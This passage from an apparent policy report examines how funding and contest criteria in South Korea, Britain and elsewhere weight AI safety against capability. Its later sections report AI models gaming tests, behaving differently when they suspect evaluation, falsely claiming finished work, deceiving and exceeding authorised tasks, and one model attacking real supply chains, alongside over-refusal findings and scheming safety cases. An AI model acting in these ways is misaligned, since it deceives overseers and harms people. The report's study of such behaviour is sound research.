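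In practice the experts would probably have noticed such a failure and marked the team down, but they had no category for safety. Their 35 points covered a team's strategy and technology, its achievements and plans, and its contribution to the wider economy. They also rechecked a minimum standard for independence, but no such standard for safety appears in the published accounts.

The teams also had little to gain on the NIA tests from further safety work. The four teams averaged 13.05 points out of 15, or 87% of the maximum, and only 0.7 points separated the best from the worst. On the AAII they averaged 38% of the maximum. Ten more points on that index's own scale added 2.5 points to a team's total, more than three times the gap between the best and worst NIA scores. A director who wanted to move up the ranking would have tried to raise the AAII score or the user ratings, even if safety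 and capability work had required the same resources.

A few points for safety are still better than none, because they give every team a reason to prevent obvious failures. They can also decide a close contest, and LG trailed Upstage by only 0.9 points. But once a model handles the standard questions well, research into failures that those questions don't reveal adds nothing to its score.

### The AI Safety Institute's part

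The Korea AI Safety Institute, a public body that opened in November 2024, studies such failures and helped to assess reliability and safety in the first review. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists, among the risks to be managed, models that could evade human control by deceiving people, bypassing safety mechanisms or copying themselves without consent. By October 2026 the institute was testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

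Unlike the French nuclear regulator at ITER, the institute had no veto. Its assessment counted toward part of a 10-point component, so a team could make up for a poor safety result with a better one in mathematics. Accounts of the second review name only the NIA as the source of the equivalent tests.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea had no procedure for checking AI models before release, although the institute had evaluated 42 models after release. Teams therefore faced no later pre-release safety review that might have made up for the small weight given to safety in the contest.

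Outsiders can't easily tell how the contest's models performed. When the institute published its list of 42 evaluations in May 2026, it named the models and the types of test but gave no results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that people in the industry suspected the institute was reluctant to expose the gap between Korean models, including those in the contest, and the leading foreign ones. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has since promised to publish as much as possible unless a company refuses. The country's first published safety evaluation, in December 2025, was of a model from Kakao, which was not one of the contest's lead companies (MLex, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, 2025).

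One set of results the institute did publish suggests why a capability score is a poor substitute for a safety test. With its counterpart in Singapore, the institute tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at the task did not reliably handle the data safely, and some claimed to have finished work without running the required tools. The AAII scores agents on completing tasks, so a team could raise its score on that part of the index without fixing either problem.

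The institute's independence is also open to question. It helped to assess safety in the first review, but it belongs to ETRI, which was a member of NC AI's consortium and so had a stake in the result. There is no sign that this helped NC AI, which finished last. If teams could have been eliminated over safety, the other teams would have had good reason to object.

### Safety work inside the teams

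LG did more safety work than the scoring seems to have required. Its technical report on K-EXAONE, the model it entered in the first review, includes two safety tests. One measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. LG built the other itself, to cover Korean social and historical sensitivities as well as more universal harms.

In the second review, LG did relatively well on safety in the NIA tests, and the experts credited its clear attention to safe and trustworthy AI, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). So reviewers can reward safety even without a category for it. But LG led SK Telecom by only 0.2 points in the experts' scores, and the panel also praised its AI agents and international partnerships, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much the safety work added to LG's score.

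LG's two tests mostly check how a model responds to harmful or sensitive requests. They are useful to a company selling its model, because an offensive answer in Korean would embarrass its customers. Neither tests for hidden goals. The same is true of much of what the contest counted as safety, so LG's record is better evidence that commercial safety testing can survive an elimination round than that alignment research can.

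ETRI is the only member of these teams that resembles a public lab. One of its research groups was working on both the safety and the performance of models that handle images and text. When NC AI lost its place in January, the consortium lost its contest support after about five months, along with any money that had been going to this safety research. Eliminating a team can therefore reduce safety work even if nobody chooses to cut it. It is unclear how much ETRI lost, because it had other projects. In December 2025 it had already released Safe LLaVA, a family of safety-focused models, and a benchmark for testing them.

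None of this shows whether a team moved people from safety to capability before a review, and the companies have not published how many staff worked on each. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) collected the priorities that the three remaining teams announced after the second review. LG planned to build a larger model to compete with the world's best, SK Telecom to help other Korean companies use its technology, and Upstage to put its model into a popular web portal and add more Asian languages. None of the three mentioned safety. Press statements are weak evidence of how a lab spends its time, but these match what the ministry scored.

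Comparing each team's safety results from one review to the next would be a better check. If they fell or stayed flat while the AAII scores rose, that would at least be consistent with capability work crowding out safety work. The ministry has the figures for both reviews, but it would need to publish the safety results separately and keep the safety test similar enough to compare them.

### Training for the test

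The second review also raised suspicion that teams had trained their models specifically for the AAII. An American data company, AfterQuery, had reportedly approached teams around July, offering data and methods that could raise their scores on chosen benchmarks. The ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Critics replied that the firm sees only a model's answers and can't tell how a team trained it, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*.

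No team has admitted to this, and Motif's high score may reflect a good model. But the dispute shows how a public score can attract outside companies that offer to improve it. The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example faced a similar temptation to drill pupils for the test. AI teams that did the same would neglect safety, as well as skills such as understanding Korean and working in Korean factories.

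Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed using foreign indices only as a pass mark or for 20% to 30% of the total. Lee argued that if they counted for more, the national budget would end up serving a foreign leaderboard (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The AAII counted for 25% in the second review, which was within this limit, but the suspicion still arose.

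### Missing the target, and what came next

None of the teams came near the project's original goal of reaching 95% of the leading models' performance. In August the leading foreign model scored 63 on the AAII, and Money Today put the score needed to meet the goal at more than 57. Motif scored 47, about three-quarters of the leader's score, and the three teams that continued scored between 31 and 37.

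If 95% had been a go/no-go milestone, the ministry would have had to end the contest. Instead, it kept the ranking and relaxed the target, much as ARPA-E does when a team falls short. The teams therefore faced more pressure from one another than from the target. A team that expected every rival to miss 95% only had to avoid finishing last.

The government responded to the shortfall mainly by planning more capability work. It intends to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027 on a separate programme for frontier AI, meaning models as capable as the world's best. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country needed it partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. According to Lee, the government is also considering incentives for finalists that join the new programme. If it adopts them, the current contest's last review could affect who gets a share of a much larger budget.

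The ministry had intended to choose the two finalists in that review by the end of 2026. According to *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026), the three teams now have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and a decision is due in mid-February. Officials and companies have discussed hiding the models' names from users.

The criteria were still under negotiation on 26 November. *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* (이, 2026) reports that Park Yun-kyu, who heads the agency managing the project, said the agency was trying to find standards that every company could accept. The review is likely to keep its overall structure, with a deeper expert assessment and a fairer user test. The published plans do not mention a larger role for safety.

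The teams have about two months left to prepare for a test whose details they don't know. Like the teams in DARPA's speech programme, they may feel they need an impressive demonstration as well as a good score. They can't be sure that time spent on safety will count in the evaluation.

The ministry has negotiated the criteria with the teams before every review. This makes it harder for losing teams to complain, though Motif did. It also means a strict safety condition would probably need the consent of companies that might fail it. They might still agree to a rule that binds all three, but each would have to trust the ministry to enforce it as firmly as it enforced the independence rule against Naver.

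### A deadline without a contest

In the United States, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in November 2025 launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research from its supercomputers and data. The order required the energy secretary to seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. It did not rank competing teams or provide for ending the programme if the department missed the date, so it put less pressure on any one lab than the Korean reviews do. Its protections concern security, such as classified information, supply chains and cyberattacks, and it set no matching deadline for showing that the platform's AI systems behave as intended.

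## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a cancelled phase in a safety programme

In South Korea's contest, safety was probably worth only a few points out of 100. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave safety far more weight in 2025, when it offered an £18 million grant for AI safety research and required the winner to have good governance and security. ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner, because commercial AI was improving faster than the agency had expected.

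Parliament created ARIA to fund research that could lead to technological breakthroughs. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The programme exists to make AI safer, so ARIA had no mission that competed with safety when it cancelled the phase.

### A guarantee instead of a test

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, argued that passing ordinary safety tests proves little about an AI model. A tester can ask only a limited number of questions, and users will later ask different ones or build the model into larger systems that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold under every plausible starting condition.

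For an electricity grid, the method would work roughly as follows. AI models help engineers describe the grid mathematically and define what counts as unsafe, such as a blackout. People check the description. A powerful AI in a secure facility then designs a controller and proves that it keeps the probability of a blackout below an agreed limit. A simple, separately verified program checks the proof. If the system can't verify that an action is safe, it switches to a more cautious backup controller. Dalrymple called this a "gatekeeper", because the outside world would use the narrow controller and never the powerful AI that designed it.

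As with DARPA's CLARA, the guarantee would be only as good as the description of the world behind it.

### How the parts depended on one another

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. Tooling teams would create a language for writing the descriptions, along with software to store them and check proofs. The machine learning team would train AI models to write descriptions, reason about them, find proofs and design controllers. Applications teams would try the method on real problems such as power grids and drug supply chains.

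ARIA's calls for proposals and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for applicants, give most of the planned budget:

| Part of the programme | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| Tooling: software and user interfaces | £14.2 million |
| Tooling: social and political questions, first phase | £3.4 million |
| Machine learning: preparing proposals | £1 million |
| Machine learning: main grant | £18 million |
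| Applications: first phase | £5.4 million |
| Applications: second phase | £8.4 million |

The main machine learning grant was about 30% of the £59 million, and the other areas depended on the team that won it. That team would approve the requirements for the tooling software by May 2026 and take over the finished code in autumn 2027. The applications teams would develop benchmarks to measure the machine learning team's success. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised the £3.4 million for researchers on the social and political side, who would look for weaknesses in how the machine learning team decided what to release.

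Some parts of the programme had their own checkpoints. The software and interface teams faced a go/no-go decision after 12 months, and ARIA planned to narrow the applications to between two and four areas in July 2026.

### Conditions for the £18 million

ARIA had planned from early on to make the funding depend on governance. In an invitation to potential applicants, ARIA (2024) asked for "highly robust governance mechanisms" that would keep the winner's decisions in line with the programme's mission. The first-phase call, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. Teams without this funding could also compete for the main grant.

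The conditions were strict because ARIA thought the research would be dangerous if it succeeded. An AI that can design a system to meet any specification could also help someone with a harmful one. The call for the second phase, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity. The winner also needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity.

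ARIA barred companies and universities from holding the grant directly because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. Applicants also needed commitments of at least £3.6 million from other funders, equal to 20% of the grant.

ARIA listed four selection criteria:

- the ability to carry out the technical research
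- the ability to build a suitable organisation around it, including its governance, security, and legal and economic model
- motivation and fit with the mission
- benefit to the UK

The criteria had no numerical weights. According to ARIA's guide to its review process, reviewers score each criterion and then the whole proposal, but the overall score is a judgement rather than a sum or an average. Reviewers can't pass or reject an applicant. The programme director recommends a winner, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision.

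Applicants had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones, which suggests how much governance mattered. ARIA combined threshold criteria with a judgement of quality, so a brilliant technical team might have made up for a slightly weaker governance plan but could not have won as an ordinary company. Most of the threshold criteria concerned who would control the technology rather than alignment. Even a good board that can stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous model can't show whether the model has hidden goals.

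In one technical question, ARIA in effect asked applicants what their team would add to progress that would happen anyway. This anticipated the reason ARIA later gave for stopping. Applicants had to propose measures of progress, find out how well existing AI tools already performed on them, and predict how the results would change over two years given general improvements in AI.

### ARIA stops the competition

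Applications were due by 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November. On 28 November it published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview in which Dalrymple explained why there would be no winner.

Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. Many of the abilities that the £18 million team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

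Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought this possible so close to the closing date but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call.

In April ARIA had warned that it might fund no one if no team gave it enough confidence, but Dalrymple's explanation concerned AI companies outside the competition, not the quality of the applicants. ARIA removed the gate before completing the selection, so no applicant failed it, and the episode can't show how reviewers would have balanced governance against technical skill.

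The case does show that a safety mission and favourable criteria don't guarantee that a funder will go ahead with a safety project. Of the rival explanations for lost safety work, progress at private labs fits this case best, although it changed the funder's plans rather than leading a lab director to move staff to capability research.

The cancellation probably cost ARIA little, since it had set aside only £1 million for preparing proposals. Applicants may have lost more. They had to find outside funders who would commit money if they won, and ARIA encouraged them to get future staff to commit on the same condition. The main account of the decision is ARIA's own, and the agency has an interest in presenting it as a sensible change of course. The rejected plans would help show whether any team offered something that commercial progress would not.

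### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and moved it to tooling, as Nora Ammann confirmed in May 2026 in the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. By then Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, had replaced Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser.

The new thesis starts instead from the problem that AI can now write software much faster than people can check it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA now wants tools that let many AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. The agents would search for proofs in parallel, and a shared database could reject any change that lacked a valid proof. People would concentrate on the specifications, because a proof that software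 meets its specification is no use if the specification is wrong.

ARIA also changed the applications area. Innovate UK Business Connect had advertised a second phase worth £8.4 million, but ARIA dropped its planned call for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few that had made exceptional progress might receive extensions. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. Such teams lost the chance to compete for the next phase for reasons unrelated to their performance.

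Dalrymple had suggested a firewall as the first demonstration. A proof can cover every possible input to a firewall if its assumptions hold, whereas ordinary tests cover only the attacks someone thought to try. Cybersecurity also promised faster results, and AI was making attacks easier. Verified software from an earlier DARPA programme had already withstood attacks aboard a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

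ARIA's latest call asks teams to build secure software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each verified system. This is close to a safety test that a developer can't pass through capability alone. However, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, companies can now apply directly, and ARIA wants teams that can get their software into real use. In the previous cybersecurity call, ARIA said it would judge applicants on their ability to move their work towards large-scale deployment. Favouring deployment may spread safer software sooner, but it rewards something different from the independent board that ARIA wanted in 2025.

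### Did the money do more good elsewhere?

The argument for the change depends on how much the £18 million team would have added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing AI tools could correctly describe 20% of a set of engineering systems in 2025, and that the team could raise this to 80% by the end of 2027. The grant would buy an improvement of 50 percentage points if commercial models would have reached 30% without the team, but only 5 points if they would have reached 75%. A funder that learns it is in the second situation should fund something else, even if the team is excellent.

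Tooling was a reasonable alternative because languages and checkers for proofs become more useful if AI companies produce models that are good at writing proofs. The cancelled team would also have spent much of its money on making AI more capable at particular tasks, and ARIA warned that the results could be misused. Moving the money to tooling may have increased the share spent on assurance.

The forecast was more convincing for writing code than for applications such as power-grid control. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models that write code, and proofs about code give those models clear feedback. Their reasons to train power-grid controllers with a proven limit on the chance of a blackout are less obvious. ARIA later dropped its planned second phase for such applications, so the programme may not show whether commercial AI would have supplied what those applications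 needed.

ARIA could also have used the applications to check its forecast. It had asked every team to estimate how far ordinary progress would go, and finishing the review would have taken only a few more weeks. The applicants wanted the grant, but their estimates might still have helped ARIA identify research that companies were unlikely to do.

### What commercial progress could not supply

Better commercial models could replace some of the planned research, but not an independent non-profit laboratory with a board obliged to put the public interest first. ARIA had devoted most of its application form to that organisation, yet its stated reasons for stopping concern the research, not whether Britain still needed the organisation. ARIA could have offered a smaller grant to build it around a different research plan, although a laboratory without a convincing technical purpose would have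 struggled to recruit.

The loss matters because the original programme was meant to change how AI developers compete. Dalrymple's founding thesis included a simple model of whether rivals would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. In this model, cooperation could become rational if the approach took less than 15 years to make advanced AI safe and offered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Dalrymple thought people at the time expected 30 years and 3%. A successful programme was meant to shift those expectations to about 13 years and 6%.

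AI companies moved ahead without waiting for the demonstration. When ARIA explained why it had changed the applications area, it said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper is less useful if people can get powerful AI without going through it. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. For these reasons, the programme, which had hoped to weaken the incentive to race, now has the more modest goal of making society more resilient to AI.

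The new plan also ties the programme more closely to private labs. ARIA will release its tools for free, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train their next models. This could make the models better at producing trustworthy software, but it would also help make them more capable. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits still depend on how reliable and well aligned the models are. The programme therefore monitors whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

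Some governance work continues within tooling, including research on how people affected by an AI system could help set its acceptable risks. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many of the theory projects as still active, and ARIA said it would not change the tooling teams' contracts or objectives. But the organisation that was supposed to maintain their code after 2027 will not exist. Ammann's list of the programme's unanswered questions includes who should look after the tools and how.

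## How gate criteria can credit safety research

ARIA cancelled its competition before its reviewers had to weigh a strong technical team against a well-governed one. A funder that faces that choice needs a rule for combining technical and governance scores, and the rule can matter as much as the scores. The funder can give safety a share of the total score or set a minimum safety score. It can also reserve money for safety research, let a separate reviewer stop work, or give credit for careful research that finds nothing.

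### Weights and minimums

A weighted criterion makes safety one component of a total score. Suppose a funder will continue only one of two teams and scores each out of 100 on capability and on safety. Team A gets 90 and 20, and team B gets 75 and 70. With a weight of 80% on capability and 20% on safety, the totals are:

- A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76
- B: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 74

Team A wins. B could have overtaken it with either 11 more points on safety or 3 more on capability, so B's director has a reason to work on capability next time. If the funder instead sets a threshold criterion, such as a minimum safety score of 50, A is eliminated however capable its model is, and only B continues.

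Weights have little effect when the teams' safety scores are close. If every team scores between 85 and 88 on safety, a 20% weight can change the gap between two teams by at most 0.6 points. The funder can use a harder test that separates the teams, or a larger weight. In the example, B wins once safety counts for more than about 23%.

The funder could also multiply the scores instead of adding them. With the same weights as exponents, A's total is 90^0.8 × 20^0.2, or about 67, while B's is about 74. A high capability score then does much less to offset a very low safety score, and a team that scores zero on safety gets a total of zero.

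A minimum doesn't reward a team for exceeding it, so B could let its safety score fall from 70 to 50 and still continue. The funder can raise the minimum at each gate, as DARPA does with the alarm limits in CyPhER Forge, or it can compare the teams that pass by weighted score.

Measurement error also matters more near a minimum. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of 100 test scenarios that a model handles correctly. A model that would handle 55% correctly in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring below a minimum of 50. With 400 scenarios, the chance falls to about 2%. Many benchmark developers don't report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

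South Korea's ministry enforced its independence rule against a strong team, which shows that a funder will sometimes hold such teams to a minimum requirement. But safety is harder to check than independence, and a safety score is useful only if the test behind it measures safety.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In 2024 many safety tests failed that condition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. To give each of 26 chat models a capability score, they combined its results on 12 capability benchmarks in the way that best captured the differences between models. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation.

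They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relationship, and −100% the reverse order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
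|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

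Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". They warned that researchers may describe capability work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. A funding gate with a badly chosen safety test would give a whole lab the same incentive.

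A safety test that partly measures capability can favor the less safe team. If each team's safety score were the average of its capability and its true safety, Team A's score would rise from 20 to 55, clearing the minimum of 50, while Team B's would rise only from 70 to 72.5. Under the 80/20 weights, Team A's lead would grow from 2 points to 8.5.

The formula used to score calibration can determine whether the score also rewards accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because its formula also rewards correct answers. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

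Ren and colleagues give a reason to deny a lab credit for a safety property that capability also improves. They accept that the property may improve, but argue that safety researchers should then turn to problems that will persist in larger models. They also want developers of new safety tests to report how strongly scores correlate with capability. A low correlation doesn't prove a test is good, since random scores would also have one.

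### What later audits found

The problem persists in newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

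One item in BBQ, a bias benchmark, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

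They also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A funder that tested only refusals of harmful requests could reward a model for refusing almost everything. Safety covers many different things, so weak agreement between safety tests does not make them all bad, but it is a reason not to combine them into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines a prominent example, HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a score people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety.

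Tests of AI agents have similar faults. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

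F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe earns an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A score that gives the safe and unsafe groups equal weight would give this strategy 0.5, no better than guessing.

A weak model can also look safe because it fails at harmful tasks. On AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored safest of 18 models. The score doesn't distinguish a refusal from an unsuccessful attempt. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A public lab that is behind on capability could pass a test like AgentHarm without doing any safety research.

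### Models that suspect a test

All these audits depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, which became harder to assume during 2026. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often recognise a test and speculate about its purpose. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

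A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. The US company Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

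In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from a single setting. Still, if a gate allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass with that line in the prompt and fail without it.

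At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen found an error in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use, where an agent working on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted success rates substantially, and giving it a false purpose shifted them substantially the opposite way. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

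A safety minimum could therefore pass a dangerous model or fail an acceptable one. The funder can test the same behaviour with several versions of the instructions and use the worst result as the score. It can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Realistic tests need more than a single question and answer, but 68% of the safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) rely on single exchanges.

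Bad test results deserve more trust than good ones. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. Under that rule, a lab could not excuse a failure by pointing out that its model had recognised the test.

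Capability tests can also be gamed. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. A funder needs hidden questions and controlled testing for both safety and capability scores.

### A reserved share of the budget

A ring-fenced budget avoids some of these problems because the funder doesn't have to measure how safe a model is. For example, Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve 25% of computing and staff spending at the European lab they propose for foundational research, to stop resources shifting to quick results. They estimate the lab would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, so the reserved share could be several billion euros.

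The Centre for Future Generations, which published the proposal, later made a similar case for RAISE, the EU's planned institution for AI in science. The centre's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* puts safety research at about 2% of the AI industry's research budget, against 50% to 90% in other industries. That comparison depends a lot on what each industry counts as safety. The centre suggests that RAISE spend heavily on trustworthiness at first and move towards applications as it solves the problem. A lab following this plan would have a reason to announce success early, so somebody outside the lab should decide when the share spent on trustworthiness can fall.

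An obvious way for a lab to get around a reserved budget is to relabel capability work as safety work. Under the 25% proposal, a director could spend the whole share on reliable reasoning, which counts as foundational but also raises benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues note that people often accept research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. The funder can reduce the risk by approving projects individually and reserving part of the share for work that doesn't raise the capability score, such as searching for hidden failures.

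A lab could also meet the annual requirement while delaying safety work until after its review. If the review were in June, the lab could spend nothing on safety until then and half its budget on it for the rest of the year, and still reach 25% for the year. If it failed the review and closed, the safety research would never happen. Monthly spending records would reveal the delay.

The EU flagships' protected work packages kept ethics researchers employed but didn't guarantee that anyone acted on their findings. ARPA-E's technology-to-market plans offer a partial remedy, because they gave the extra work its own milestones and advisers. Funders could similarly require a lab to respond in writing to each safety finding before its next review.

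### A reviewer who can stop work

A separate reviewer with a veto, like the nuclear regulator at ITER, can force a lab to respond to safety concerns. A benchmark score rarely gives the reviewer enough to judge. One alternative is a safety case, in which the lab argues that its system is safe and must support each step of the argument with evidence.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, shows how one can work for scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives its developer to pursue a different goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

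- To cause harm by scheming, a model must understand its situation and get around the people or systems watching it.
- Researchers test both abilities with tasks that should be easier than successful scheming in real use.
- The model fails the tasks.
- It is therefore very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully.

The researchers made this case for the Gemini models of the time. A reviewer could challenge any step, for example by asking whether the tasks were easy enough or whether the model failed on purpose. The argument also weakens as models improve. A model that often notices when it is being tested may already understand its situation too well for this kind of safety case, and its developer would then need to show that monitoring would catch harmful behavior. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make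 AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so this is becoming harder to show.

The lab shouldn't judge its own safety case, and neither should officials who need the lab to succeed. A government testing body is a better candidate. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the AI Security Institute independently tests leading models before and after release. The factsheet describes cooperation with developers but no power to stop them. Petropoulos and colleagues propose two independent expert boards for their lab, one for its mission and one for scaling and deployment. The boards would guide the lab in public, but the member countries would keep final control.

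A reviewer with a veto might still approve a weak case because it depends on the lab for information or is under political pressure. The best protection against this is separate funding, direct access to the model and a second team paid to find flaws in the argument. Without agreed tests for alignment, the reviewer might also demand proof that nobody can provide. It can prevent this by publishing in advance what evidence it will accept for each stage and limiting its approval to that stage.

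Alignment tests have already stopped a release at a private company. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Eleven days before the Reuters report, OpenAI had said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

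OpenAI made this decision while competing with other companies, so commercial pressure doesn't always override a safety test. But OpenAI had set the standard itself and could have changed it. The penalty was also limited, because OpenAI lost a release but kept its funding, and it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November. If failing an alignment test meant closing a public lab, the lab would have a strong reason to hide problems and the reviewer would hesitate to fail it. A reviewer would find it easier to veto one model or training run while the staff were still paid.

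### Credit for finding nothing

Safety researchers often look for a problem and don't find it, or try a method that doesn't work. If a gate rewards only positive results, they have a reason to choose easy questions or exaggerate what they found. A funder can instead give full credit for a negative result if the team ran the study well. Manso's model of innovation supports this, since in the model the best way to motivate exploration includes tolerating early failure.

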